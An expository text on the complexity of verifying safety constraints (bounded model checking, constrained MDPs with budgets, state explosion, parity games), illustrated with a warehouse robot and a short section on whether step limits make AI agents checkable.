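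The formula contains a copy of the system's variables for each step, so its size grows in proportion to k. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) describes how hardware tools start with the initial states and raise k one step at a time. The solver keeps the clauses it has learned, so this is usually faster than solving each formula from scratch.

When k is at most polynomial in the length of the description, a violating run is a short certificate, and the problem drops from PSPACE to NP. A short horizon alone does not guarantee that the problem gets any easier than this. Suppose a system reads 100 arbitrary bits at the start and the constraint is a formula over those bits. Checking the initial states is a SAT problem even with no steps. In this form, model checking is NP-hard at a constant horizon, so it has no XP algorithm unless P = NP. Bounded planning is in XP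 only because it has a single initial state and an explicit list of actions, which together limit the number of runs.

If the formula for each step up to k is unsatisfiable, no modelled run violates the constraint within k steps. For software, *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) stresses that the result also depends on the loop and recursion limits and on any simplified model that replaces surrounding code. Behaviour that the model omits could still violate the constraint, even at the first step.

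Checking up to a fixed bound is enough for programs that never run past it. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) describes how ESBMC adds an unwinding assertion to each loop, which fails if the loop could continue past the bound. If all these assertions pass, the guarantee covers every run of the program; otherwise, it holds only up to the bound. This method works well for cryptographic code whose loops always process exactly 256 coefficients.

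For systems that run indefinitely, we need a completeness threshold, which is a number of steps such that, if no violation occurs within them, none ever will. When the constraint concerns single states, the threshold can be the length of the shortest route to the most distant reachable state. Hardware tools may report a property as proven once they have searched deep enough, as *MPBMC* (2026) describes. If they run out of time first, they report it as undetermined, along with the depth they reached. A threshold can be exponentially large. The 30-bit counter reaches its last state only after more than a billion steps, so checking the first million leaves almost all of its states unexamined.

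Finding the exact threshold can be as hard as the original problem, but a solver can look for an upper bound. If every run of k + 1 steps repeats a state, then every reachable state is within k steps of the start. This bound can be much higher than the threshold. If the robot could move between any two of its 40 zones in one step, it could reach every zone within one step, but the bound would be 39 because a run could take 39 steps without repeating a zone.

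*Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) lists k-induction among the methods that can complete a bounded check. K-induction first checks the opening k steps, then shows that no k consecutive safe states, starting anywhere, can lead to an unsafe one. Together, these two parts prove the constraint for runs of any length. The second part can fail even when the system is safe, because it also covers states the system never reaches.

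### When the states are listed

The exponential horizons above come from compact descriptions. If someone has listed all N states and the transitions between them, even an unlimited horizon is manageable. We mark the violating states, then in each round mark every state with a transition to a marked one. After t rounds, the marked states are those from which a violation is possible within t steps. No new states can be marked after N − 1 rounds, so N − 1 is a completeness threshold.

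Backward induction extends this to systems with chance. Let p_t(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within t steps from state s. It is 1 if s already violates the constraint and 0 if s is safe and t = 0. Otherwise,

p_t(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_(t−1)(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Each round uses the values from the round before, so the running time grows linearly with the horizon.

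Suppose the robot has 40 zones, 100 battery levels, 20 damage levels and two load states, which makes 160,000 states. With four moves per state and two possible outcomes per move, 60 rounds take about 77 million updates. A laptop can do this in seconds, despite the astronomical number of possible routes, because the calculation merges routes that arrive in the same state. But if the state also has to record which of 20 parcels the robot has delivered, the number of states rises to about 1.7 × 10^11, even though the horizon is still 60 rounds. Tracking the battery and damage budgets in finer units also adds states, because it requires more levels of each.

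### A hazard at step 11

Suppose the robot leaves its charger with 11 units of charge, each move uses one unit, and there is no other charger. The constraint forbids an empty battery away from the charger. A bounded check of 10 steps correctly finds no violation within those steps, because the robot always has at least one unit left. A check of 11 steps finds a route that strands the robot.

One remedy is to stop the robot after ten moves so a worker can carry it back and recharge it. The 10-step check then covers the battery on every trip, since each trip starts with the same charge. It may not cover damage, because recharging does not repair the robot. If a trip can add two points of damage and the lifetime budget is 20, a check that starts from zero damage will pass, but the eleventh trip can exceed the budget. To catch this, the check has to start from every damage level that an earlier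 trip could have left.

Another remedy works without a limit on the horizon. Let b be the remaining charge and d the number of moves to the charger. The robot may make any move if b is at least d + 2, and otherwise it must move towards the charger. If b is at least d at the start, it stays at least d after every move, so b can reach 0 only at the charger. Checking the start and one arbitrary move therefore proves that the battery constraint holds for any number of moves.

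### Does a time limit make an AI agent checkable?

The results above suggest that limiting how many steps an AI agent may take makes it checkable when the agent has a short list of commands, someone has modelled what each command does, and every session starts from a state that the check has covered. Without a short list of commands, a step limit does little. An agent with 1,000 commands and ten steps has 10^30 possible sequences, and W[2]-hardness makes it unlikely that a general method can avoid an exponent that grows with the number of steps. If an agent writes free text from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it can choose among about 10^470 messages of 100 tokens in a single step. A checker cannot enumerate that many messages, so it would need a proof that covers many of them at once.

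The definition of a step also matters. If an agent may write a script and run it, one command can set off a million operations, so a limit of ten commands does little to bound the length of the run. The limit has to apply to the script's operations, or the checker has to prove that the script's loops end, as unwinding assertions do for C programs.

An agent's actions can take effect after it stops. If its tenth action schedules a file deletion for midnight, the violation happens after the session has ended. The horizon then has to include the later steps of the computer the agent ran on, and the next session's check has to start from the files and permissions the previous session left.

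## Cost precision and the number of budgets

Measuring the robot's battery and damage in finer units gives it more states. A battery measured in whole percentage points has about 100 levels, and one measured in thousandths of a point has about 100,000. Cost precision is the number of bits needed to write the cost of one move. It matters little for checking some finished policies but a great deal for finding a good one, and each extra budget multiplies its effect.

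### What it means to stay within a budget

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state and a horizon H. At each step the robot chooses an action, which earns a reward, incurs a cost and leads to a next state. The reward, cost and next state may all be random. With d budgets, each cost is a list of d numbers. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

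That constraint can take several forms, which McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treats within one framework.

| Constraint | Condition on the costs c₁, …, c_H | Meaning for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | the average of c₁ + … + c_H is at most B | trips stay within the budget on average |
| Chance | c₁ + … + c_H exceeds B with probability at most δ | at most, say, one trip in 100 overspends |
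| Almost sure | c₁ + … + c_H is at most B with probability one | every trip ends within the budget |
| Anytime | for every t, c₁ + … + c_t is at most B, with probability one | no trip exceeds the budget at any moment |

The almost-sure and anytime constraints differ only if a cost can be negative, as when the robot recharges. Suppose the robot starts with 10 units of energy, needs 12 to reach a charger and gets 5 back there. Its total cost is 7, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but it would run out of energy before reaching the charger. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) points out that a car cannot run on fuel it expects to have or will have later.

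A two-step example from their paper shows how much the choice of constraint matters. The first step costs either the whole budget B or nothing, with equal probability. At the second step, the robot may make a delivery that earns x and costs B. Under the anytime constraint, the best policy delivers only if the first step cost nothing, and it earns x/2 on average. A policy that does not remember the first cost can never deliver safely, so it earns nothing. Under the expectation constraint, the robot may deliver with probability 1/2 regardless of the first cost. Its average cost is exactly B, but one run in four costs 2B. The weakness of a chance constraint is that further overspending makes no difference once a run has exceeded the budget.

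Linear programming finds an optimal policy under expectation constraints in polynomial time if the policy may choose actions at random. Randomness never helps under an anytime constraint. Every action the policy might pick has to be safe, so it may as well always pick the best one. Linear programming does not work for anytime constraints because the optimal value can jump as the budget changes. If the only worthwhile delivery costs exactly B, reducing the budget even slightly below B drops the optimal value from x to zero.

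### One budget, then two

Suppose a robot passes a series of optional jobs in a fixed order. Job i earns v_i and drains w_i units of battery, and the robot can either take it or skip it. This constrained MDP is deterministic, with one state and two actions. Choosing the jobs with the highest total value that the battery can support is the knapsack problem. McMahan and Zhu use this translation to show that the anytime problem is NP-complete even in this setting. Finding some policy that stays within a single budget is easy, because backward induction can minimise the worst-case total cost instead of maximising reward.

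With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard. Suppose each leg h of a trip offers a long, smooth aisle that drains x_h units of battery and a short, rough one that causes x_h units of damage. Let each budget be half the sum of all the x_h. Battery drain and damage together add up to the full sum, so the robot stays within both budgets only if it splits the numbers into two groups with equal sums. If the legs are 3, 5, 6 and 8, each budget is 11, and the robot can take the smooth aisle for 3 and 8 and the rough one for 5 and 6. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. Accepting a lower reward does not make the problem easier, because any algorithm that guarantees a fraction of the best reward must still find a policy within both budgets.

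Both reductions need large numbers. In subset sum, a close relative of these problems, the question is whether some of n given numbers add up to a target T. We can go through the numbers one at a time and record which totals up to T are reachable. This takes about n · T steps, as Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues recount in *SETH-Based Lower Bounds for Subset Sum and Bicriteria Path*. For 30 numbers and a target of 1,000, that is 30,000 steps. If the numbers have 60 bits each, T can exceed 10^18, which makes the method impractical.

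Checking a finished policy can avoid the difficulty. Suppose the policy chooses each move based on the current step and one of 80 states, which record the robot's zone and whether it is carrying a parcel. For each budget, we compute the largest total cost that any run could have accumulated on reaching each state at each step. The policy violates an anytime constraint exactly when one of these maxima exceeds its budget. With 20 moves, two budgets and two possible costs per move, this takes at most 512,000 additions, whatever the precision of the costs. Taking the maximum over all actions as well shows whether any sequence of actions could exceed a budget.

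This shortcut has limits. If a policy's actions also depend on how much it has spent, its state must include that amount. For a chance constraint, knowing the largest total is not enough, because the checker must compute the probability that the total exceeds the budget B. If each of n costs occurs independently with probability 1/2, computing this probability means counting the subsets whose sum exceeds B. An exact polynomial-time method for this would imply P = NP.

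### Adding the amount spent to the state

To find an optimal policy, McMahan and Zhu turn the anytime problem into an ordinary MDP without a constraint. The robot only has to remember its total cost so far, not its whole history, because that total and the current state are enough to determine which actions are safe now and what can happen next.

The algorithm therefore works with pairs of a state and the total cost so far, beginning with the start state and a total of zero. From each pair, it keeps only the actions whose every possible cost leaves the total within budget, and it adds every pair those actions can lead to. After H rounds, it has a finite list of pairs. It then solves the MDP on these pairs by backward induction, assigning a value of minus infinity to any pair with no safe action to continue. If the starting pair gets that value, no policy satisfies the constraint.

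Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has to make three moves, each either short (cost 3) or long (cost 4). After one move, the possible totals are 3 and 4. After two, they are 6, 7 and 8. From 6 either move is safe, from 7 only a short one is, and from 8 neither is. The forward pass identifies 8 as a dead end only after reaching it, while the backward pass identifies it in advance, so the robot avoids making two long moves.

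The forward pass keeps the list short by including only totals that some run can produce, although a total could in principle be any real number. Sequences with the same total share an entry. In this example, four sequences of three moves stay within the budget, but they produce only two totals, 9 and 10.

### Cost diversity

McMahan and Zhu define the cost diversity D as the largest number of different totals that can occur at any one step. It governs the running time. There are H steps with at most S · D pairs each, where S is the number of states. From each pair the algorithm tries A actions, and each action can lead to S next states with n possible costs. The total is

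O(H · S² · A · n · D),

and the finished policy takes up O(H · S · D) space.

D depends on cost precision. Suppose the costs for one budget have k bits each and share the same smallest unit. Measured in that unit, every cost is a whole number between −(2^k − 1) and 2^k − 1. After at most H steps, the total lies between −(2^k · H − 1) and 2^k · H − 1, so it has fewer than 2^(k+1) · H possible values. With d budgets, each total is a list of d such numbers. Therefore

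D ≤ (2^(k+1) · H)^d = H^d · 2^((k+1)d).

For a fixed number of budgets, the exponential part of the running time depends only on the cost precision k and the rest is polynomial, so the problem is FPT in k. If k grows no faster than the logarithm of the instance's size, the running time is polynomial.

For a trip of 20 moves, the robot has 80 states, four actions and two possible costs per action. The times are based on a billion steps per second and a hidden constant of 1.

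| Budgets | Bits per cost | Bound on D | Time at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 640 | under a second |
| 1 | 20 | about 42 million | 12 hours |
| 2 | 4 | 409,600 | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | about 262 million | 3 days |

Adding two budgets at four bits of precision is worse than adding 16 bits to a single budget. At 20 bits, storing the policy could also take about 67 billion entries.

The bound does not take the budgets into account, so the true D is often much smaller. If costs are never negative and the budget is B units, there are at most B + 1 totals. A robot with 100 battery levels and 20 damage levels has only 2,000 combinations, far fewer than 409,600. D is also smaller when few different costs occur. If every move drains one of two amounts, the total after h moves depends only on how many moves drained the larger one, so there are at most h + 1 totals, even if each amount has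 64 bits. With four different amounts and 20 moves, there are at most 1,771. In the worst case, D doubles at each step. This happens with optional jobs that cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because every subset of them has a different total.

### Why the number of budgets stays in the exponent

Small costs alone do not make the problem tractable if the number of budgets is unlimited, as a reduction from graph colouring with three colours shows. At step h, the robot chooses one of three colours for vertex h. Every edge has three budgets of 1, one for each colour, and colouring a vertex costs 1 from the matching budget of each of its edges. Two neighbours with the same colour would spend 2 from a budget of 1, so a policy within all budgets is a valid colouring. All costs are 0 or 1, so the problem is NP-hard even at a constant cost precision. Unless P = NP, it therefore has no XP algorithm parameterised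 by k alone.

Taking the number of budgets d as a second parameter gives an XP algorithm, since H^d is polynomial for each fixed d. An FPT algorithm is unlikely, because we can reduce bin packing to this problem. Bin packing, the problem of fitting items into d bins of equal capacity, is W[1]-hard in d even when the item sizes are at most polynomial in the number of items. In the reduction, each bin has a budget, and for an item of size a, the robot chooses a bin and then uses one unit of its budget at each of the next a steps. Every cost is again 0 or 1, and the horizon is the total size of the items. An algorithm with running time f(k, d) times a fixed polynomial would therefore imply FPT = W[1].

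### Does computer hardware already limit the precision?

McMahan and Zhu remark that their algorithms take polynomial time on any real system because modern computers use fixed-precision numbers. They add that the running time can still be prohibitive when k or d is large.

The first part is true only in a sense that has little practical use. With k = 64 and one budget, the bound on D for 20 moves is about 7 × 10^20. This is a constant multiple of H, but no computer could store the table. The same reasoning would make every problem easy, because every real computer has a fixed amount of memory and so a fixed number of possible inputs.

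Floating-point numbers make the problem worse, because the bound on D assumes that all costs share one smallest unit. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, but its exponent gives it a range from about 2^−1074 to 2^1024. Writing every such number in one common unit takes about 2,100 bits per number. Storing the running total as a 64-bit number limits it to 2^64 values, but the hardware then rounds the sums. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so a robot whose total had reached that figure could keep making one-unit moves without increasing its total. A safety check should count in whole units to avoid this rounding.

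In the paper's experiments, run on ordinary hardware, McMahan and Zhu drew the costs of optional jobs at random between 0 and 1. Almost every subset of such costs has a different total, so D roughly doubles with each step. The exact method took about a minute at H = 15, with up to 32,768 totals, and was too slow at H = 20. With 53 significant bits, D could keep doubling for about 50 steps before fixed precision stopped it.

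### Rounding the costs

Engineers can partly choose the precision of costs, so a natural remedy is to measure them in coarser units. McMahan and Zhu choose a unit ℓ and round each cost down to a multiple of it. Any policy that stays within the true budget also does so under the rounded costs, so the best such policy is still available and the algorithm finds one at least as good. Rounding lowers each step's cost by less than ℓ, so a run of H steps may exceed the true budget, but by less than H · ℓ.

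Setting the rounding unit to ℓ = ε · B / H, where B is the budget and H is the number of moves, limits overspending to a fraction ε of B. With a budget of 100, 20 moves and ε = 5%, the unit is 0.25. If no cost is negative, there are at most 401 rounded totals, however many bits the original costs had.

A robot cannot exceed its battery capacity by 5%, but it can plan with a smaller budget. If the algorithm is given a budget of 100/1.05, or about 95.2, its policy never uses more than 100. The policy's value may be much lower than the optimum, since it is only guaranteed to match the best policy for a budget of 95.2. For example, if the only route to an important delivery needs 98, the algorithm may reject it even though the robot could have taken it safely.

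If the version that allows overspending finds no policy, no safe policy exists. If the version with the reduced budget finds a policy, that policy is safe. If only the first version finds a policy, the question is still open, and a smaller ε may settle it.

Recharging, which counts as a negative cost, allows a single move to cost much more than the budget, because an earlier recharge can offset it. McMahan and Zhu prove that if such costs have no limit, finding a policy that has optimal value and exceeds the budget only slightly is NP-hard. Their method requires the largest cost to be either at most a polynomial multiple of the budget or polynomial in the instance's size. A battery meets this requirement, since no move can use more than a full charge.

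In the experiments, the rounded method took about two seconds at H = 100 with ε = 0.1, and at most 0.0008 seconds with ε = 1, which allows a policy to spend twice the budget. The budget was 100 and each cost was at most 1, so the robot could safely take every job. The same was true of the exact run at H = 15, where the budget was 15. Budgets this large produce the most totals and so test the algorithms' speed, but they make the answers trivial. With ε = 1, the rounding unit at H = 100 is also 1, so practically every cost rounds down to zero and the algorithm has only one total to track.

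A separate comparison is a better test of solution quality. For horizons from 10 to 50 and budgets of 0.1 and 10, McMahan and Zhu ran both rounded versions on ten random instances each. The version that may overspend gives an upper limit on the optimal value, and the version that never overspends gives a lower limit. The two values were close even in the worst trial at each horizon. These instances had one state, one budget and independent random costs, so the results are weak evidence about a robot with two budgets, for which finding any safe policy can be hard.

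### Rounding rewards instead

With one budget, an algorithm can keep the costs exact and give up a little reward. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents an algorithm that gives each state a demand, which is the reward the robot must still earn on average, and looks for the lowest-cost way to meet it. Rounding the demands down can lose some reward, but it cannot make the robot exceed the budget.

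If a move can lead to several states, the robot has to decide how much reward to demand from each of them. This is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan solves it approximately by going through the next states one at a time and rounding the running sum. The result is a policy that stays within budget and earns within ε of the optimum, in time

O(H⁷ · S⁵ · A · r³ / ε³),

where r is the largest reward for one step. The number of bits in the costs does not appear, except in the time each addition takes. For one anytime budget, then, high precision is a serious obstacle only to finding the exact optimum. The same method works for a single expectation or almost-sure constraint, but not for a chance constraint, since even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies one of those is NP-hard.

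Because the exponents are so large, this result is more a proof that a polynomial algorithm exists than a practical method. For 20 steps, 80 states and four actions, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^19 computation steps before multiplying by r³/ε³. The simpler method of tracking rounded costs will often be faster, but its guarantee is different.

McMahan's 2025 paper allows several kinds of constraints at once, such as an anytime limit on a robot's battery use and a chance limit on damage. The robot carries an allowance for each constraint and divides it among the possible next states. For an expectation constraint, the cost of the current move plus the average allowance passed to the next states must not exceed the current allowance. The resulting policy has at least the optimal value, but it may exceed each budget by ε. For a chance constraint, the probability of exceeding the relaxed budget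 may also be slightly above δ.

With m constraints, the bound on the running time includes the factor H^(6m+1) · S^(4m+2). For three constraints, H = 20 steps and S = 80 states, this factor is more than 10^51. McMahan proves that some limit on m is necessary, because if m grows as fast as any fixed root of the instance's size, it is NP-hard to find a policy that even comes within ε of satisfying all the constraints.

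### When the budget itself is the parameter

We could also use the budget k as the parameter instead of precision, and ask whether a plan of total cost at most k exists. Aghighi and Bäckström studied this question for SAS+ planning problems in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*. In classical complexity terms, cost-optimal planning is PSPACE-complete whether costs are integers or fractions and whether or not they can be zero, but these differences greatly affect the complexity when the budget is the parameter.

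If every action costs a positive whole number, the problem is W[2]-complete, as it is when we limit the number of actions. When costs are not too large, we can replace an action of cost 5, for example, with a chain of five actions of cost 1, using an extra variable as a lock so that no other action can interrupt the chain. A budget of k then allows at most k actions.

If actions can be free, the problem is NP-hard even with a budget of zero. When every action is free, every plan has cost zero, so checking for a plan within budget is the same as checking whether any plan exists. A small budget then doesn't limit the plan's length.

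Fractional costs cause a similar problem. If the robot has one full charge and each move uses 1/60 of it, the budget is 1 but the robot can make 60 moves. We can turn any question about plans of at most k actions into one about plans of cost at most 1 by giving every action a cost of 1/k. The first question is NP-hard when k is part of the input, so the problem with fractional costs is NP-hard even with a budget of 1. Rescaling the costs to whole numbers does not help, because it also raises the budget parameter, from 1 to 60 in the robot example.

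These results match some practical experience. At the 2008 International Planning Competition, no planner that tried to minimise cost did as well as the baseline, which ignored costs. Aghighi and Bäckström suggest replacing each action's cost c with λc + b, where λ and b are positive whole numbers. This brings the problem back to W[2], but the planner may then choose a plan that is shorter than the true optimum and has a higher original cost. For a safety budget, an engineer would still have to check the chosen plan against the original costs.

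### Lower bounds that have lost their premise

The simple method for subset sum takes time proportional to T, which can be exponential in the number of bits. Abboud and colleagues proved that, under SETH, this dependence is close to the best possible: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that no algorithm runs in time T^(1−ε) · 2^(δn). With k-bit numbers, the factor of roughly 2^k could not shrink to 2^(0.99k) without adding a factor exponential in n. The refutation of SETH in October 2026 removed the basis for this claim. *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time* (2026), which measures running time by the largest number Δ, likewise used SETH to rule out a time of about n + Δ^0.99.

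One older bound rests instead on the conjecture that set cover, the problem of covering n elements with as few of m given sets as possible, needs about 2^n time. If the conjecture holds, the bound rules out time T^(1−ε) times a polynomial in n. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, the new algorithms for 3-SAT also give subexponential algorithms for set cover when the sets have bounded size. They do not directly settle the case where sets can have any size, so the bound can still rest on the conjecture for that case.

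Planning the robot's route with two budgets is a closely related problem. The zones are vertices, and each passage has two numbers, battery drain and damage. Finding a route from one zone to another within both budgets is the bicriteria path problem. An algorithm from 1966 solves it in about L · m steps for m passages and a battery budget of L. With 160 passages and a budget of 100, that is about 16,000 steps. Abboud and colleagues showed that, under SETH, no algorithm could improve this to roughly L + m. That bound is also no longer supported, because it depends on SETH.

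Abboud and colleagues also found algorithms whose running time does not depend on precision. If one of the two criteria takes only λ different values, one algorithm takes O(n^(λ+2)) time on a graph with n vertices. If the route passes through only k zones, the time is about n^⌈(k+1)/2⌉ instead of the n^k of brute force. For 40 zones and k = 10, that is about 4 billion steps instead of 10^16. Their evidence that this exponent is optimal relied on a conjecture about finding k numbers with a given sum. The best-known case of that conjecture, k = 3, was also disproved in October 2026.

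For subset sum, the running time of meet-in-the-middle also depends mainly on how many numbers there are. The method splits the n numbers into two halves, lists all the subset sums of each half and looks for one sum from each that together reach the target, which takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For 40 optional jobs, that is about a million steps instead of a trillion. *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (2026) gives the first algorithm with a smaller exponent that works on all instances, but the exponent only falls from 0.5n to just over 0.49999n.

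Because subset sum is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in both n and k unless P = NP. But P ≠ NP alone doesn't rule out an algorithm with a factor of 2^√k in place of 2^k. With 64-bit costs (k = 64), that factor would be 256 instead of about 1.8 × 10^19.

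## Size of the state space, the specification and the abstraction

Backward marking checks a safety constraint quickly given a list of the system's states and transitions, but most systems do not come with such a list, and writing one out is often impossible. The constraint can also add work, because checking it may require recording facts about the past that the system's state leaves out.

### Checking a listed system against a formula

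Engineers write constraints for model checkers in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". A formula of linear-time temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. G p means that p holds at every step, and F p means that p holds at some step. A system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. The robot's battery constraint is

G ¬(empty ∧ ¬charger),

where "empty" and "charger" are labels on states.

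Computation tree logic (CTL) also has quantifiers over the runs that start from a state, A for all of them and E for at least one. In CTL the battery constraint is AG ¬(empty ∧ ¬charger). CTL can also express AG EF charger, which means that from every state the robot can reach, at least one run leads to a charger. No LTL formula is equivalent to this one, because LTL formulas are evaluated on one run at a time, and a single run doesn't determine which other runs are possible.

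The standard CTL algorithm, which Clarke, Emerson and Sistla published in 1986, goes through the subformulas from smallest to largest and marks the states where each one holds. The battery constraint has six subformulas, from "empty" up to the whole formula. For the whole formula, the checker keeps the states that backward marking leaves unmarked. Each subformula takes one pass over the system, so the running time is proportional to the size of the system times the length of the formula. The robot has 160,000 states and 1.28 million transitions, so the check takes about 8.6 million steps.

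To find a run that violates the formula, an LTL checker translates the negated formula into an automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the violating runs. It then pairs every state of the system with every state of the automaton and searches the pairs. For a formula of length ℓ, the automaton can have 2^O(ℓ) states, so checking takes time 2^O(ℓ) times the size of the system. This makes LTL model checking FPT in the length of the formula, although it is PSPACE-complete when formulas can be arbitrarily long. Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli argued in 1985 that this running time is acceptable because specifications tend to be short, while programs tend to be long.

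Suppose the robot may not carry a parcel until it has passed through the inspection bay. In LTL this is

¬load W bay,

where W ("weak until") allows for the bay never being reached, as long as the robot then never carries anything. The automaton has three states: waiting, cleared and violated. The robot's own state does not record whether it has visited the bay, so the pairing adds that information, at the price of at most 480,000 pairs.

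Other formulas of modest length take much more computation to check. An engineer can use a model checker to find a delivery route by having it check the claim that no run visits all 20 delivery zones, since any counterexample is such a route. The automaton then needs a state for each set of zones already visited, which is 2^20 states. With 160,000 robot states, there are about 1.7 × 10^11 pairs of robot state and automaton state. There would be as many states if the robot's own state recorded the deliveries, so moving that record from the model to the formula doesn't make the search space smaller.

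### State explosion

Engineers usually describe a system as components that run in parallel and sometimes move together. A system of k components with s states each has s^k joint states. Ten copies of the robot have about 10^52 joint states. Even if we track only which of 40 zones each robot is in, the ten robots have about 10^16 joint positions.

Stéphane Demri, François Laroussinie and Philippe Schnoebelen took the number of components as the parameter in *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (2006). Listing and searching the joint states takes about s^k steps, so checking a fixed constraint is in XP. It is unlikely to be FPT, because they showed that even deciding whether the system can reach a given state is W[1]-hard.

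A small construction shows why. It starts from the version of clique that picks one guest from each of k groups. Each group gets a component that picks one of the group's guests on its first move and then stays on that guest. Another component, a counter, goes through the pairs of groups in a fixed order. To get past a pair, the counter must move jointly with both groups' components, and this joint transition exists only if the two guests they picked are friends. The counter can therefore reach its last state exactly when the chosen guests form a clique.

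The construction uses k + 1 components. Taking formula length as a second parameter does not help, because the constraint "the counter never reaches its last state" has the same length for every k. If FPT ≠ W[1], an assumption that still stood after October 2026, no algorithm can solve the problem in time f(k) · s^c for a fixed c. Under Szeider's hypothesis about clique on a grid, the exponent of s must grow in proportion to k.

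Limiting the size of the components helps even less than limiting their number, because the problem is PSPACE-complete even when each component has only two states.

These bounds cover arbitrary components, but real ones often have structure that can make verification easier. For example, if the ten robots are interchangeable, we only need to know how many are in each zone, which leaves about 8.2 billion positions instead of 10^16. Verification can also be easier when the graph of interactions is close to a tree, as measured by its treewidth.

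### Parity games and the number of priorities

A worker in the warehouse can close an aisle at any moment. The robot has to stay safe whatever the worker does, so we model verification as a game on a graph with the worker as the opponent. The controller chooses the next edge at some vertices, and the environment, here the worker, chooses it at the others.

In a parity game, each vertex has a priority, a whole number from 1 to m, and the play goes on forever. We let the controller win if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For the robot, ordinary states could have priority 1, chargers priority 2 and violations priority 3, where the robot can never leave a violation state. The controller then wins exactly when the robot never violates the constraint and visits a charger infinitely often.

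Other verification problems can also be expressed as parity games. As *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains, we can translate any LTL formula into a deterministic parity automaton, and combining that automaton with a game graph gives a parity game. Model checking for the μ-calculus, a fixed-point logic that can express everything in CTL and LTL, also reduces to parity games. Finding the winner of a parity game is in both NP and coNP (*Computational Complexity*, 2024), because the winner always has a memoryless strategy, one that depends only on the current vertex, that can be checked in polynomial time.

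For decades the best algorithms had m in the exponent of n, the number of vertices. The exponent fell from about m to m/2 and then to m/3, but this still only placed the problem in XP. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gave an algorithm that removes m from the exponent when m is small compared with n.

The algorithm of Calude and colleagues detects loops. If the controller follows a memoryless winning strategy, every loop in the play has an even largest priority, since otherwise the environment could repeat the loop forever and win. Recording the last 2n + 1 vertices would be enough to detect a loop, but the number of possible records would be enormous, so the algorithm instead tracks sequences of 1, 2, 4, 8, … visited vertices in which the largest priority between each vertex and the next is even. For each length, it stores only the largest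 priority seen at or after the end of the sequence. Shorter sequences combine into longer ones as the play goes on. Once a sequence has more than n vertices, some vertex must occur twice, so the play has gone through a loop whose largest priority is even.

The record consists of about log n numbers between 0 and m, so there are roughly n^(log m) possible records. Pairing records with vertices turns the parity game into the simpler game of reaching a completed record, which an algorithm can solve in time proportional to its size. The total is

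O(n^(⌈log m⌉+6)).

This is quasipolynomial, since the exponent grows only with the logarithm of m. When m is small, the count is lower because the nonzero numbers in a record never decrease as the sequences get longer. There are then on the order of 2^m · n² records, so the running time is O(2^m · n⁴). If m is less than log n, Calude and colleagues bound the total by O(n⁵). If m is at least log n, then n is at most 2^m and the first bound depends on m alone, so parity games are FPT in the number of priorities. With 1,000 vertices and eight priorities, 2^m · n⁴ is about 2.6 × 10^14 steps, which takes about three days at a billion steps per second, and each further priority doubles that time.

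The number of vertices can be a bottleneck, but the number of priorities rarely is, because it is likely to be small. The usual translation of an LTL formula first produces a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run visits certain states infinitely often, and then a deterministic parity automaton. From a Büchi automaton with q states, the construction that Calude and colleagues cite gives a parity automaton with 2 · q^q · q! states and 2q priorities. For q = 5, that is 750,000 states and 10 priorities. For q = 8, it is more than 10^12 states but only 16 priorities.

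Parity conditions are a favourable case compared with Muller conditions. In a coloured Muller game, the winner can depend in any way on which of m colours occur infinitely often. Calude and colleagues solve these games in time O((m^m · n)⁵) and prove that no algorithm achieves O((2^m · n)^c) for any constant c unless FPT = W[1]. For eight colours, m^m is about 17 million, while 2^m is 256.

### Parity games in polynomial time

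In November 2025, *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) announced a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games that repeatedly removes regions whose winner is already settled. Specialists did not adopt it. In October 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) and *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) both still cited only quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games. OpenAI's results from that month, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), gave quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games as well.

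A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games followed in November 2026. It uses mean-payoff games, in which each move earns a reward and the controller tries to maximise the long-run average. To translate a parity game, we give a vertex of priority p the reward n^p if p is even and −n^p if p is odd. When both players use memoryless strategies, the play ends in a loop of at most n vertices. If p is the largest priority in the loop, the rewards of the vertices with smaller priorities add up to at most (n − 1) · n^(p−1) in absolute value, which is less than n^p. The average is therefore positive exactly when p is even.

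The rewards in this translation reach 10^24 for a game with 1,000 vertices and eight priorities. Older deterministic algorithms for mean-payoff games took time proportional to the rewards, which is the same dependence on precision that makes budgets slow to verify. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose number of operations does not depend on the rewards. It keeps a strategy for each player, computes what each strategy guarantees, and improves both so that the gap between the two guarantees at least halves in every round. The possible gaps fall into polynomially many narrow bands, so the gap closes after polynomially many rounds. This puts parity games in P, along with μ-calculus model checking on a listed system.

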